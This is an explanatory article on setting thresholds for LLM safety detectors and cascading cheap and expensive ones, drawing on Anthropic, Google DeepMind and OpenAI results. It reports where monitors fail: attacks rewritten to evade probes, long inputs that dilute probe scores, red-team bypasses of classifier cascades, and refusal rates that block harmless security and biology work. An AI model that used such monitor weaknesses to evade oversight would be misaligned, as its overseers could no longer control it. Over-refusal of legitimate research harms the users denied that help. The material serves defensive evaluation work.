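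The 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues set for their classifiers is a cap of this kind, but it doesn't determine the refusal rate in deployment. On Anthropic's own traffic, a pair of classifiers calibrated this way refused 0.073% of queries, and the single classifier that replaced it refused 0.038%. Both rates are below the cap, but the first is nearly twice the second. Some of the difference may come from the traffic, because the two systems guarded different Claude models.

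In Karne's study, the error was in the opposite direction: thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. Karne set the thresholds on 10,000 prompts, so chance alone would rarely move the true rate outside 0.8% to 1.2%. Most of the excess must come from differences between the two collections.

### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated thresholds

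People use "calibrated" to describe two properties of a detector. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the outputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.3 are unsafe. Its threshold is calibrated if the developer has chosen it to produce a particular error rate, such as 0.1% false positives. A calibrated threshold doesn't require scores that are meaningful as probabilities, since only their order matters.

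If a detector's probabilities are calibrated, the operator can flag an output when its probability of being unsafe exceeds A ÷ (A + M), where A is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad a miss is. This threshold is about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because the probabilities already include it.

For the same reason, the probabilities become wrong when the base rate changes. The support vector machines that Majhi and colleagues tested convert their scores into probabilities by isotonic calibration, which fits a rising step curve to the share of malicious examples at each score. In the mixed data set, 55% of the prompts were malicious. Suppose such a detector gives a prompt a 99% chance of being malicious. If the base rate were 0.1% and nothing else changed, the correct probability would be

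odds = 99 × (0.45 ÷ 0.55) × (1 ÷ 999) = 0.081, a probability of about 7.5%

A developer who knows both base rates can make this correction without retraining. No similar correction exists for a change in the attacks themselves. On attacks from sources left out of training, the cheap classifiers in Majhi and colleagues' study confidently labeled 72% of the prompts benign. The probabilities for these errors look the same as those for correct verdicts, so a developer can't use them to spot the errors.

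### Conformal risk control

A threshold set on a limited sample may, by chance, produce fewer errors on that sample than in use. Conformal risk control corrects for this by choosing a slightly stricter threshold, and its guarantee holds for any sample size and any kind of score.

Suppose a developer has n labelled safe outputs and chooses a threshold that flags k of them. If a new safe output comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The detector will flag it only if it lands in one of the top k + 1 places. Its chance of being flagged is therefore (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), and to keep this below a limit ε the developer chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

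(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

This guarantee holds on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. The threshold from any one sample can still have a false-positive rate above the limit. With 10,000 safe outputs and a limit of 0.1%, the rule allows 9 flags, and there is a 46% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1%.

A stronger version makes this unlikely by requiring that, for 95% of possible samples, the threshold's true rate is within the limit. For yes-or-no errors, the developer can calculate it from the binomial distribution. It allows fewer flags for a limit of 0.1%:

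| Safe outputs in the sample | Flags allowed, average guarantee | Flags allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 |

The 3/n rule also gives the 3,000 cases in the second row. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that statisticians had worked out such minimum sample sizes for Neyman and Pearson's approach before anyone monitored language models. At low rates, the number of cases needed depends heavily on the choice of formula. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes a more general bound that adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) to the measured error rate, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 95% confidence, this margin alone stays above 0.1% until n reaches about 1.8 million.

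That paper also controls a different quantity, the average error among released outputs. Such a guarantee can be meaningless when the hazard is rare. The operator of the invented service could run no detector and still promise that at most 0.1% of released outputs are unsafe.

Developers can limit misses in the same way, using labelled unsafe outputs. To guarantee an average sensitivity of 95%, they need at least 19 unsafe cases, with none missed. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%, they need 59.

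All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell which source each came from. They also assume correct labels. If some calibration outputs labeled "safe" are unsafe, the developer will count correct flags as false alarms and set the threshold higher than necessary. The guarantee also covers only the error the developer chose to control. For example, a detector that ignored the text and flagged 1 output in 1,000 at random would meet a 0.1% limit on false alarms but miss 99.9% of unsafe outputs.

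### A monitor with one calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply conformal risk control to outputs that a model produces in steps. A second model, the verifier, scores the safety of the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Because longer outputs create more chances for a false alarm, they calibrate the threshold on whole outputs, counting an output as flagged if the score at any step falls below it.

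*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, reports a comparison of this monitor with e-valuator, a more complicated method that uses the whole history of scores. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much better the history fits an unsafe output than a safe one. The results are for a 20% limit on false alarms. The first two rows concern wrong answers to mathematics problems. FineHarm consists of single exchanges with harmful content, and Anthropic Red Teaming consists of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

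| Test | Caught by simple monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Point of alarm, simple monitor | Point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple monitor matched its rival on three of the four tests and generally raised alarms earlier in the output, but it caught far fewer unsafe outputs on the fourth test, the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two harmful-content tests to the verifiers. They used a model trained on FineHarm's training data for one and the general-purpose Llama Guard for the other.

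Even when a monitor stays within its false-alarm limit, most of its alarms can be false. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. If the monitor's false-alarm rate reached the 20% limit for both models, about 92% of its alarms on Mistral's answers would be right, but only 29% of its alarms on Haiku's. Even the FineHarm result would mean 199,800 false alarms and 995 correct ones in the invented service. The experiments used limits of 5% and above, so they don't show how much the monitor would catch at 0.1%.

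Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probability the answering model assigned to its least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of Mistral's wrong answers using this signal and over 90% using the separate verifier. A developer can set the same false-alarm limit for a good signal or a poor one, so they have to measure sensitivity separately.

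In another experiment they controlled misses instead, which e-valuator can't do. The monitor kept misses within the chosen limits, but at strict limits it raised many false alarms, especially on Haiku's answers.

### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To compare the probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same job, they combined the error rates on nine test sets into a single weighted average.

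| Test sets | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, short and very long | False alarms | 50 each |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests, single and over several turns | False alarms | 2 each |
| Attack requests: short, very long, over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests rewritten to get past the detector | Misses | 5 each |

The harmless cybersecurity requests resemble attacks. In one, the user asks how a past data breach happened. Kramár and colleagues accept an occasional false alarm on such requests, but want almost none on ordinary ones, which are far more common.

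These weights apply to error rates, so the relative weight of one miss and one false alarm depends on the base rate. In the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is 9,990 false alarms, and one percentage point of misses is 10 missed outputs. Weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore makes one miss as bad as about 100 false alarms. If only 1 output in 100,000 were unsafe, the same weights would make one miss as bad as about 10,000 false alarms.

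Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. They changed the weight once, to 5, because the thresholds set with the lower weight let too many attacks through, and they published both sets of results. The table below ranks the detectors under each weight. The weighted errors can't be compared across columns because the weights differ.

| Detector | Error, misses weighted 5 | Rank | Error, misses weighted 1 | Rank |
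|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1 | 1.32% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 2 | 0.94% | 4 |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 6 | 0.88% | 2 |
| Larger version of selected probe | 2.74% | 7 | 0.87% | 1 |
| Standard attention probe | 3.53% | 9 | 0.94% | 3 |

Flash falls from first place to eighth in the second comparison, where misses matter less. Its errors stay the same because it answers only yes or no, while the probes can use higher thresholds. The probe that wins the second comparison wrongly flags 0.11% of short ordinary requests, against 0.25% for Flash, but it misses 18% of short attacks and 70% of the rewritten ones, against 9% and 21% for Flash.

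The standard attention probe ranks third in the second comparison even though it misses 92% of the very long attacks. A weighted average can hide a nearly complete failure on one kind of attack, so an operator might also set a minimum sensitivity for each kind. The differences among the leading detectors are also uncertain, because the error bars are wide and often overlap. Kramár and colleagues sent the cases a probe was unsure about to Flash, and the combination had a lower error than either detector alone.

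### When the traffic differs from the test data

The very long requests in the Gemini study contain whole code repositories, and those in the harmless set average more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short requests and used short requests to choose the thresholds, so the results on long requests show how a detector performs when a developer puts it to a new use. All results below are from the comparison that gave misses a weight of 5.

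| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Same design, trained on long requests too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| 20-part maximum probe | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11% | 55% |

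The standard attention probe gives every token a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can therefore dilute a short harmful passage. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the rest of the text can't dilute it. However, taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer text gives harmless passages more chances to score highly. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens in each of its 20 parts caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long ordinary requests.

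Training on long requests also fixed the standard probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones alone. Language models that read the text can also perform poorly, as Flash-Lite's results show. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of rewritten attacks.

An operator watching false alarms would not have noticed the standard probe's failure on long requests. The probe flagged none of the 812 long ordinary requests, so its false alarm rate would have looked better on long requests than on short ones. If half of all attacks came in long requests, its overall sensitivity would be about 51%, compared with 90% in a test on short requests.

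### Which guarantees lapse, and when to test again

A guarantee covers only the conditions under which the developer calibrated the detector. A limit on false alarms depends on the distribution of safe outputs, and a limit on misses depends on the distribution of unsafe ones. Calibrated probabilities depend on both distributions and on the base rate of unsafe outputs.

| What changes | False-alarm limit | Limit on misses | Calibrated probabilities |
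|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Holds | Holds | Lapse |
| The kinds of safe output | Lapses | Holds | Lapse |
| The kinds of unsafe output | Holds | Lapses | Lapse |
| The model that a probe reads | Lapses | Lapses | Lapse |

A threshold chosen by the cost rule can also become wrong when the costs or the base rate change, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Attackers who adapt to a detector change the kinds of unsafe output, so a limit on misses does not protect against them.

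Operators should therefore retest a detector before they allow longer inputs, add a language, open the service to a new group of users or update the monitored model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proposes an audit that applies the existing threshold to the new data, which shows how the detector would have performed without adjustment. Choosing a new threshold first would hide any failure of the old one. If the audit fails, the operator can recalibrate on part of the new data and test on the rest.

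Rechecking the false alarm rate takes fairly little work, because the flag rate on a random sample of recent outputs gives an upper bound without any labelling. For a new kind of input, such as very long requests, the sample must contain only that kind. Otherwise, a high error rate on a small part of the traffic will barely affect the overall rate.

Measuring a detector's misses requires fresh unsafe examples of each kind, and the flag rate is a poor substitute. If the hypothetical cheap detector's sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, its flags would drop only from 50,900 to 50,450 per million, or less than 1%. If the expensive detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, its flags would drop from 1,899 to 1,499 per million. An operator would probably notice the second drop, but couldn't tell from the flags alone whether the detector had become worse or users had become better behaved. Testing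 the detector on at least 59 new unsafe cases of each important kind would distinguish the two.

A retrained probe needs a full test even if its design and training data stay the same, because a different random starting point can change its error rate. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. For one design, the weighted error on the test data was 7.6% for the typical version, 4.5% for the version they kept, and 2.2% for the best of the hundred.

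Continual testing creates another statistical problem, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only a single look at the data. An operator who computes a new one every day will eventually see a sign of trouble when nothing has changed. Schirmer and colleagues point to confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid however often the operator looks. Researchers have used them to test whether a deployed model's error rate is still acceptable. Some versions work without new labels, but they infer errors from other signals, which may become unreliable when the traffic changes.

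## Using a cheap detector to decide what the expensive one checks

The operator of the invented service can use both detectors in a cascade. The cheap detector checks every output and passes on, or escalates, only some of them to the expensive detector. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Paul Viola and Michael Jones for finding objects in images. Fast tests discarded most of the image, so the slower tests ran only on what was left.

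### What a cascade saves and what it loses

In the simplest cascade, the operator blocks an output only if both detectors flag it. The cheap detector checks all 1,000,000 outputs at 1 unit each and flags 50,900, of which 950 are unsafe. The operator immediately releases the other 949,100, including 50 unsafe ones. The expensive detector then checks the 50,900 flagged outputs at 100 units each, for a total of 5.09 million units. If its errors are independent of the cheap detector's, it flags 855 of the unsafe outputs and about 50 of the safe ones.

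| | Cheap detector alone | Expensive detector alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 950 | 900 | 855 |
| Misses | 50 | 100 | 145 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 | 50 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 47% | 94% |
| Cost, in units | 1 million | 100 million | 6.1 million |

The cascade costs 6% as much as running the expensive detector on everything and raises a twentieth as many false alarms, but it misses 145 unsafe outputs instead of 100. Of the 145, the expensive detector wrongly clears 95, and the cheap detector releases the other 50 without sending them to the expensive one. The expensive detector would have caught 45 of those 50, but even a perfect one would leave the cascade missing all 50 because it checks only what the cheap detector flags.

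Running the expensive detector on everything would catch the extra 45 but use 93.9 million more units and raise 949 more false alarms, or about 2.1 million units and 21 false alarms for each additional catch. Lowering the cheap detector's threshold is usually a better way to raise sensitivity, because its false alarms now trigger a second check instead of blocking an answer. Suppose a lower threshold gave it a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The cascade would then catch 891 unsafe outputs, raise about 200 false alarms and use 21.1 million units. Each additional catch would take about 416,000 units, a fifth of what it takes when the expensive detector checks everything.

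The average cost per output is

cost = cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the expensive check

When unsafe outputs are rare, nearly everything the cheap detector escalates is a false alarm, so its false-positive rate largely determines the total cost. Each additional percentage point adds 9,990 outputs for the expensive detector to check, at a cost of about 1 million units. The cost of the cheap detector also limits the saving. If it costs a third as much as the expensive one, a cascade of the two will cost at least a third as much as using the expensive detector alone.

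The operator also needs a rule for outputs that the expensive detector fails to judge because it crashes, runs out of time or returns an unclear answer. Noumi and colleagues found that automated attack-testing tools often record such cases as failed attacks, which makes the tested system look safer than it is. A cascade that releases unjudged outputs also treats them as safe. If the expensive detector failed to judge 10% of the unsafe outputs it received, and these were released, the invented cascade would catch about 770 unsafe outputs instead of 855. Noumi and colleagues recommend a separate label for unjudged cases so that nobody counts them as safe.

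### When both detectors make the same mistakes

If the two detectors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. The cheap detector's ratio of 19 and the expensive detector's ratio of 900 give the cascade a ratio of 17,100. The odds that an output is unsafe start at 1 to 999, and alarms from both detectors raise them to about 17 to 1, which is the 94% precision in the table.

The two detectors' errors are probably not independent, because the safe outputs that the cheap detector flags are atypical. For example, an answer to a virology student may share much of its vocabulary with a dangerous answer, and the expensive detector may wrongly flag it too. If the expensive detector repeats 1% of the cheap detector's false alarms instead of 0.1%, the cascade raises about 500 false alarms, and its precision falls from 94% to 63%.

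An ordinary test of the expensive detector would not reveal this problem, because its specificity across all traffic could still be 99.9% even if half of its 999 false alarms fell on outputs that the cheap detector also flags. If all 999 fell on such outputs, the cascade's precision would be 46%, about the same as the expensive detector's alone. The operator should therefore measure the expensive detector's false-positive rate on safe outputs that the cheap detector has flagged. These are easy to collect, since 98% of flagged outputs are safe. By the 3/n rule, finding no false alarms in 3,000 of them would support a rate below 0.1%.

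Overlap among the unsafe outputs matters much less here. With these sensitivities, the number of unsafe outputs that both detectors flag must be between 850 and 900 out of 1,000. The cascade does best when the expensive detector would also have missed the 50 that the cheap one releases, because the cascade then catches as many as the expensive detector would alone.

Noumi and colleagues use a cascade to clean up the reports of their attack-testing tool. In their example, the pattern-matching scorer, with a likelihood ratio of 3, passes its alarms to an AI judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If 5% of attacks succeed and the errors are independent, precision rises from 14% to 57%. If the judge instead repeated the scorer's verdict on half of the alarms and judged only the rest independently, it would confirm 92.5% of the real successes and 55% of the false ones.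 Its likelihood ratio would fall from 8.5 to 1.7, and precision would be only 21%.

They conclude that two prompts to the same underlying model amount to one detector with an extra delay. This conclusion comes from their mathematical model, not from an experiment, and is probably too strong as a general rule. A second prompt can help if it adds information, such as the earlier conversation or a more detailed policy. But rewording the question adds no knowledge, so a model that doesn't recognise a dangerous compound under an unusual name will probably miss it with both prompts.

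Experiments suggest that detectors complement each other better when they work from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers, one about three times the size of the other, and got a modest improvement over either alone. Averaging the larger classifier with a linear probe let through far fewer attacks and used less compute. All three detectors were trained on similar data, but only the probe uses the guarded model's activations. The probe and the larger classifier also ranked attack attempts less similarly than the two classifiers did. This comparison used only attack attempts, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the larger classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

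Two detectors' errors can be correlated even when few of them overlap. Majhi and colleagues compared a support vector machine with Mamba-130M, a small language model, on attacks from familiar sources and found that only 23% of their errors overlapped. Each was wrong on about 4% of prompts, so if their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 2% to 4%, depending on how overlap is counted. The detectors complement each other, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate how well they work together.

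### Who decides after escalation

A cascade can also let the cheap detector decide some cases alone, or combine its score with the expensive detector's. The table compares these designs with the simple cascade.

| Design | Very high cheap score | Moderately high cheap score | Low cheap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate all flags | Expensive detector decides | Expensive detector decides | Output passes |
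| Escalate only the uncertain middle | Cheap detector blocks | Expensive detector decides | Output passes |
| Average after escalation | Both scores count | Both scores count | Output passes |

Suppose 600 of the invented cheap detector's 50,900 flags have very high scores, and 400 of those outputs are unsafe. If the operator blocks all 600 without a second check, the cascade catches 895 unsafe outputs instead of 855, because the expensive detector would have wrongly cleared 40 of them. False alarms rise from 50 to 250. The cost barely changes, since 50,300 outputs still need the expensive check. When unsafe outputs are rare, blocking the highest-scoring outputs without a second check saves very little money, so the operator should do it only if the cheap detector is more reliable than the expensive one on those outputs.

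Averaging two detectors' scores keeps the evidence from both. Operators usually combine the scores as logits, the logarithms of the odds. Independent evidence multiplies odds, so it adds logits, and an average ranks outputs in the same order as a sum. Anthropic's production cascade gives a probe's logit a weight of 0.55 and a classifier's logit a weight of 0.45. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 (a probability of 95%) and the classifier gives it −1 (27%), the combined logit is 1.2 (77%). The classifier alone would probably have cleared the exchange. Averaging can also preserve a probe's false alarm that the classifier would have corrected, so the operator has to set the threshold on the combined score.

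In all three designs, an output that the cheap detector scores low passes without a second check. Majhi and colleagues measured how much this can reduce detection. Their cascade applied keyword rules, then the decision-tree classifier LightGBM, and sent a prompt to the language model Mamba-130M only if LightGBM's score was between 0.35 and 0.65. The cheap stage confidently labelled 72% of unfamiliar attacks benign, so they never reached Mamba-130M. The cascade caught about 40% of the unfamiliar attacks, while Mamba-130M alone caught 97.5%.

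That comparison makes Mamba-130M look somewhat better than it is. The test set had only 100 harmless prompts, and the published rates imply that the model wrongly flagged about 41 of them. Its F1 of 0.981 was slightly below the 0.985 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Widening the cascade's uncertain range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised its F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, but any moderately wider range still excludes attacks with scores near zero.

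The same study shows that adding a cheap stage can make a cascade worse. On familiar attacks, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting keyword rules in front of it lowered the F1 to 0.911, even though Mamba-130M checked the uncertain cases. The rules decided about 18% of the prompts without passing them to either classifier, so the classifiers could not correct the rules' mistakes.

### What Anthropic's cascades saved

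Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to replace the single classifier that reads a prompt and its reply together. In the first, a small classifier screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing, and it escalated about 10% of traffic.

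If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 0.43, which is 1/3 for the small classifier plus 0.1 for the escalated traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so making the larger one cheaper would save little. Even if the small classifier escalated nothing, the cascade would still cost a third as much as the larger classifier alone.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced, but most of that saving came from the larger classifier's newer model and more efficient serving system. These changes alone cut the cost by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 from cascading itself, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the total of 0.43.

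The production cascade screens traffic with a linear probe instead of a small classifier. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards, and adds almost no compute. In a month of shadow deployment that began in December 2025, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The classifier it escalated to therefore checked about 110 exchanges for every one the system would have refused.

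Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system uses about one-eighth of the first cascade's compute and one-fortieth of the single classifier's. If the newer classifier again accounts for a factor of 3, the probe and the cascade together account for a factor of about 14. This fits the escalation rate, since checking 5.5% of traffic can cut a classifier's compute by a factor of 18 at most. In an earlier test on recorded attack attempts, the same approach was more accurate than the larger classifier and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving was smaller in production because the probe escalated a larger share of traffic.

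The reduction in refusals depends on which older system is used for comparison. Anthropic's paper compares the production cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the company's first classifiers, but the team's rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. The first cascade refused 0.036%, so the production cascade would refuse about 140 more exchanges per million. The systems ran at different times and guarded different models, which may explain part of the difference. On these figures, the production cascade reduced computing costs compared with the first cascade but did not reduce refusals.

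### How strong the evidence of robustness is

For each system, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to bypass it. The testers had eight target questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when a single method got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the last column follow from the counts, assuming that failures occur independently.

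| System | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production cascade has the lowest failure rate, but its one failure is too few to establish that it is the most robust of the four, as the paper claims. If it were as robust as the separate classifiers, which had 13 failures, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. One more failure would have doubled its rate to 10 per million, slightly above the rates of the first cascade and the single classifier.

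Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries, or about 8 per million, compared with 19 per million for the separate classifiers. A difference this large in their favour would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time, which is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break. All three judge the reply together with the prompt, and that change alone could explain the improvement, without the cascades or the probe. The results are compatible with cascading having reduced robustness only slightly, which would be a valuable finding given the compute it saves, but the intervals are too wide to confirm it.

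The test conditions also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, in which case the cascades are more robust than the raw comparison suggests. But the systems also guarded different models. The queries are not independent trials either, because one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea and succeed several times with it.

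Cunningham and colleagues also report that the quickest serious failure to find in the production cascade took 30 hours, by the tester's own estimate, which was longer than for any other system. This comparison favours the system with the fewest failures, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery. The five failures found in the first cascade took 33 hours on average.

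No paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against either the first cascade or the production cascade. Experts outside the paid programme did find one against the first cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. A clean result from 198,000 queries is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a skilled and persistent attacker. The team also found during testing that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the classifiers work, so developers need to test the whole system and not only its detectors.

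### Gemini's uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues use a probe that passes requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a prompted Gemini model. To choose the two cut-offs, they start from the case where Gemini judges every request. They then move groups of requests back to the probe from the bottom and top of its scoring range, each time choosing the group that adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Repeating this gives the lowest error available for each number of Gemini calls.

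The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending more increased the error, because the probe was more accurate than Flash on requests where the probe's score was extreme. The cascade can therefore be both more accurate and cheaper than the expensive detector alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash, was a worse choice for the uncertain requests at every budget, even though the team left out the cost of its reasoning.

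Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. This figure probably comes from a different setting than the one with the lowest error, because sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the requests were of similar length.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The team also chose the best settings using the test data, which tends to make them look slightly better than they are. The test includes attacks that score low on the probe. The probe alone missed 42% of the attacks rewritten to get past a detector, and Flash can catch only the missed attacks whose probe scores fall in the uncertain range.

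### OpenAI's topic filter

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cheap detector is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology at all. Only biological content goes on to the more expensive detector, a reasoning monitor, which is an AI model that works through the content before deciding whether the user may see it. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so OpenAI can aim for very high sensitivity in the classifier. In March 2026, OpenAI applied the same biological safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking as it had to GPT-5.

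The expensive detector has a harder job behind a topic filter, because every safe output it receives is about the dangerous subject. Suppose all 1,000 unsafe outputs in the invented service and 3% of the safe ones concerned biology, and the filter recognised them all. It would escalate 30,970 outputs, for a total cost of 4.1 million units. If the expensive detector kept its false-positive rate of 0.1%, the cascade would catch 900 unsafe outputs and raise 30 false alarms, a precision of 97%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless biology, there would be 300 false alarms, and precision would fall to 75%. An outsider judging such a system therefore needs the expensive detector's false-positive rate on harmless biology, not on general traffic.

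The approach also requires the hazard to have a recognisable topic. It suits biological weapons better than deception or an agent's destructive command, which can occur in a conversation about anything. If the filter doesn't classify dangerous content as biology, the monitor never checks it.

### Who receives the false alarms

A cascade removes false alarms that only one detector would raise. The remaining false alarms are harmless outputs that both detectors flag, and many of them are probably responses to people who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons. These people can have harmless requests blocked regularly even when the average false-positive rate is very low.

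Kramár and colleagues' results show the difference for cybersecurity. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of a user's 20 harmless requests is flagged, assuming independent errors.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, harmless security requests | At least one in 20, ordinary | At least one in 20, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6% | 95% |
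| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 13% | 75% |

Flash is the better detector for ordinary users but the worse one for security professionals. The difference between the two detectors on security requests is uncertain, because they raised only about 21 and 10 false alarms on roughly 150 requests. Those requests were also chosen to resemble attacks, so a professional's everyday questions may trigger fewer false alarms. Even so, the gap between ordinary and security requests is far too large to be chance. False alarms also cluster on the same users, so some professionals will be blocked more often than the rates in the table and others less often.

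Biologists may face the same problem with Anthropic's production cascade, because the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. If the probe only decided what to escalate, its false alarms would use extra computing time, and the classifier could correct them. But the probe also supplies 55% of the final score, so some of its mistakes may remain uncorrected. The overall flag rate of 0.05% doesn't show how often scientists are flagged. If they sent 1% of all exchanges and received 80% of the flags, 4% of their exchanges would be flagged.

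Detectors block some research because they apply their rules correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a category of high-risk biology that covers any substantial help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this can include work on vaccines and treatments. If a monitor flags a vaccine researcher under this definition, OpenAI would count the flag as a hit when scoring the monitor. Helping that researcher would require a narrower rule or an exception for verified users, since a more accurate detector would still flag the work.

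A false positive can also affect more than one answer, because OpenAI uses the same safeguards to find accounts for human review and possible enforcement. A false-positive rate counts a student who rewords a question the same as a laboratory that loses access to a tool in the middle of a project. To include these harms when setting thresholds, an operator would need to record how often flagged users in each profession have harmless purposes and how the interruption affected them.

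## What makes a chemical marker reliable, and which AI failures have something similar

The detectors described so far rely on signs that safe outputs can also show, such as a topic, a choice of words or a pattern of activations. A carbon monoxide alarm is simpler because it measures only the concentration of one gas. That gas is a marker, a single measurable quantity that reliably shows a particular hazard is present. If an AI failure had a marker, developers could screen for it with little compute and few errors. A few narrow failures have one, but dangerous instructions and harmful intent lack most of the properties that make carbon monoxide easy to detect.

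### Why carbon monoxide alarms work

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, carbon monoxide forms carboxyhaemoglobin in the blood, which inhibits the body's intake of oxygen. An alarm that measures the gas therefore measures the hazard itself and doesn't have to infer it from something that usually accompanies it.

Carbon monoxide is also scarce in ordinary air. According to EPA's *What is the average level of carbon monoxide in homes?*, levels average 0.5 to 5 parts per million (ppm) in homes without gas stoves and are often 5 to 15 ppm near properly adjusted stoves. US alarms must sound at 70 ppm if the gas persists. Levels come closer to that threshold near poorly adjusted stoves, where they may reach 30 ppm or more. ICC's *UL 2034 Short History* (2005) reports that, to limit nuisance alarms, the US standard has required alarms since 1998 not to sound during 30 days at 30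 ppm.

A stable physical relation connects the concentration of carbon monoxide to a detector's reading. *How Do Carbon Monoxide Detectors Work?*, from the US standards laboratory NIST, describes the most common sensor, in which carbon monoxide reacts at electrodes in a conducting solution and raises the electric current by an amount that depends on the concentration. This chemistry is the same everywhere, so an alarm that works in the laboratory should also work in homes where it was never tested. A probe that works on an AI model may stop working when a developer updates that model.

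Manufacturers can also check their alarms against known quantities of the gas. NIST's *Carbon Monoxide in Air or Nitrogen* lists 15 standard mixtures, from 10 ppm to 13%. Brookman (2014), in *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034*, reports how staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission used a standard mixture to calibrate their gas analysers and then exposed alarms to fixed concentrations. These are the results for 48 alarms of four models:

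| Concentration | Required time to alarm | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 ppm | 60 to 240 minutes | 69 to 159 minutes |
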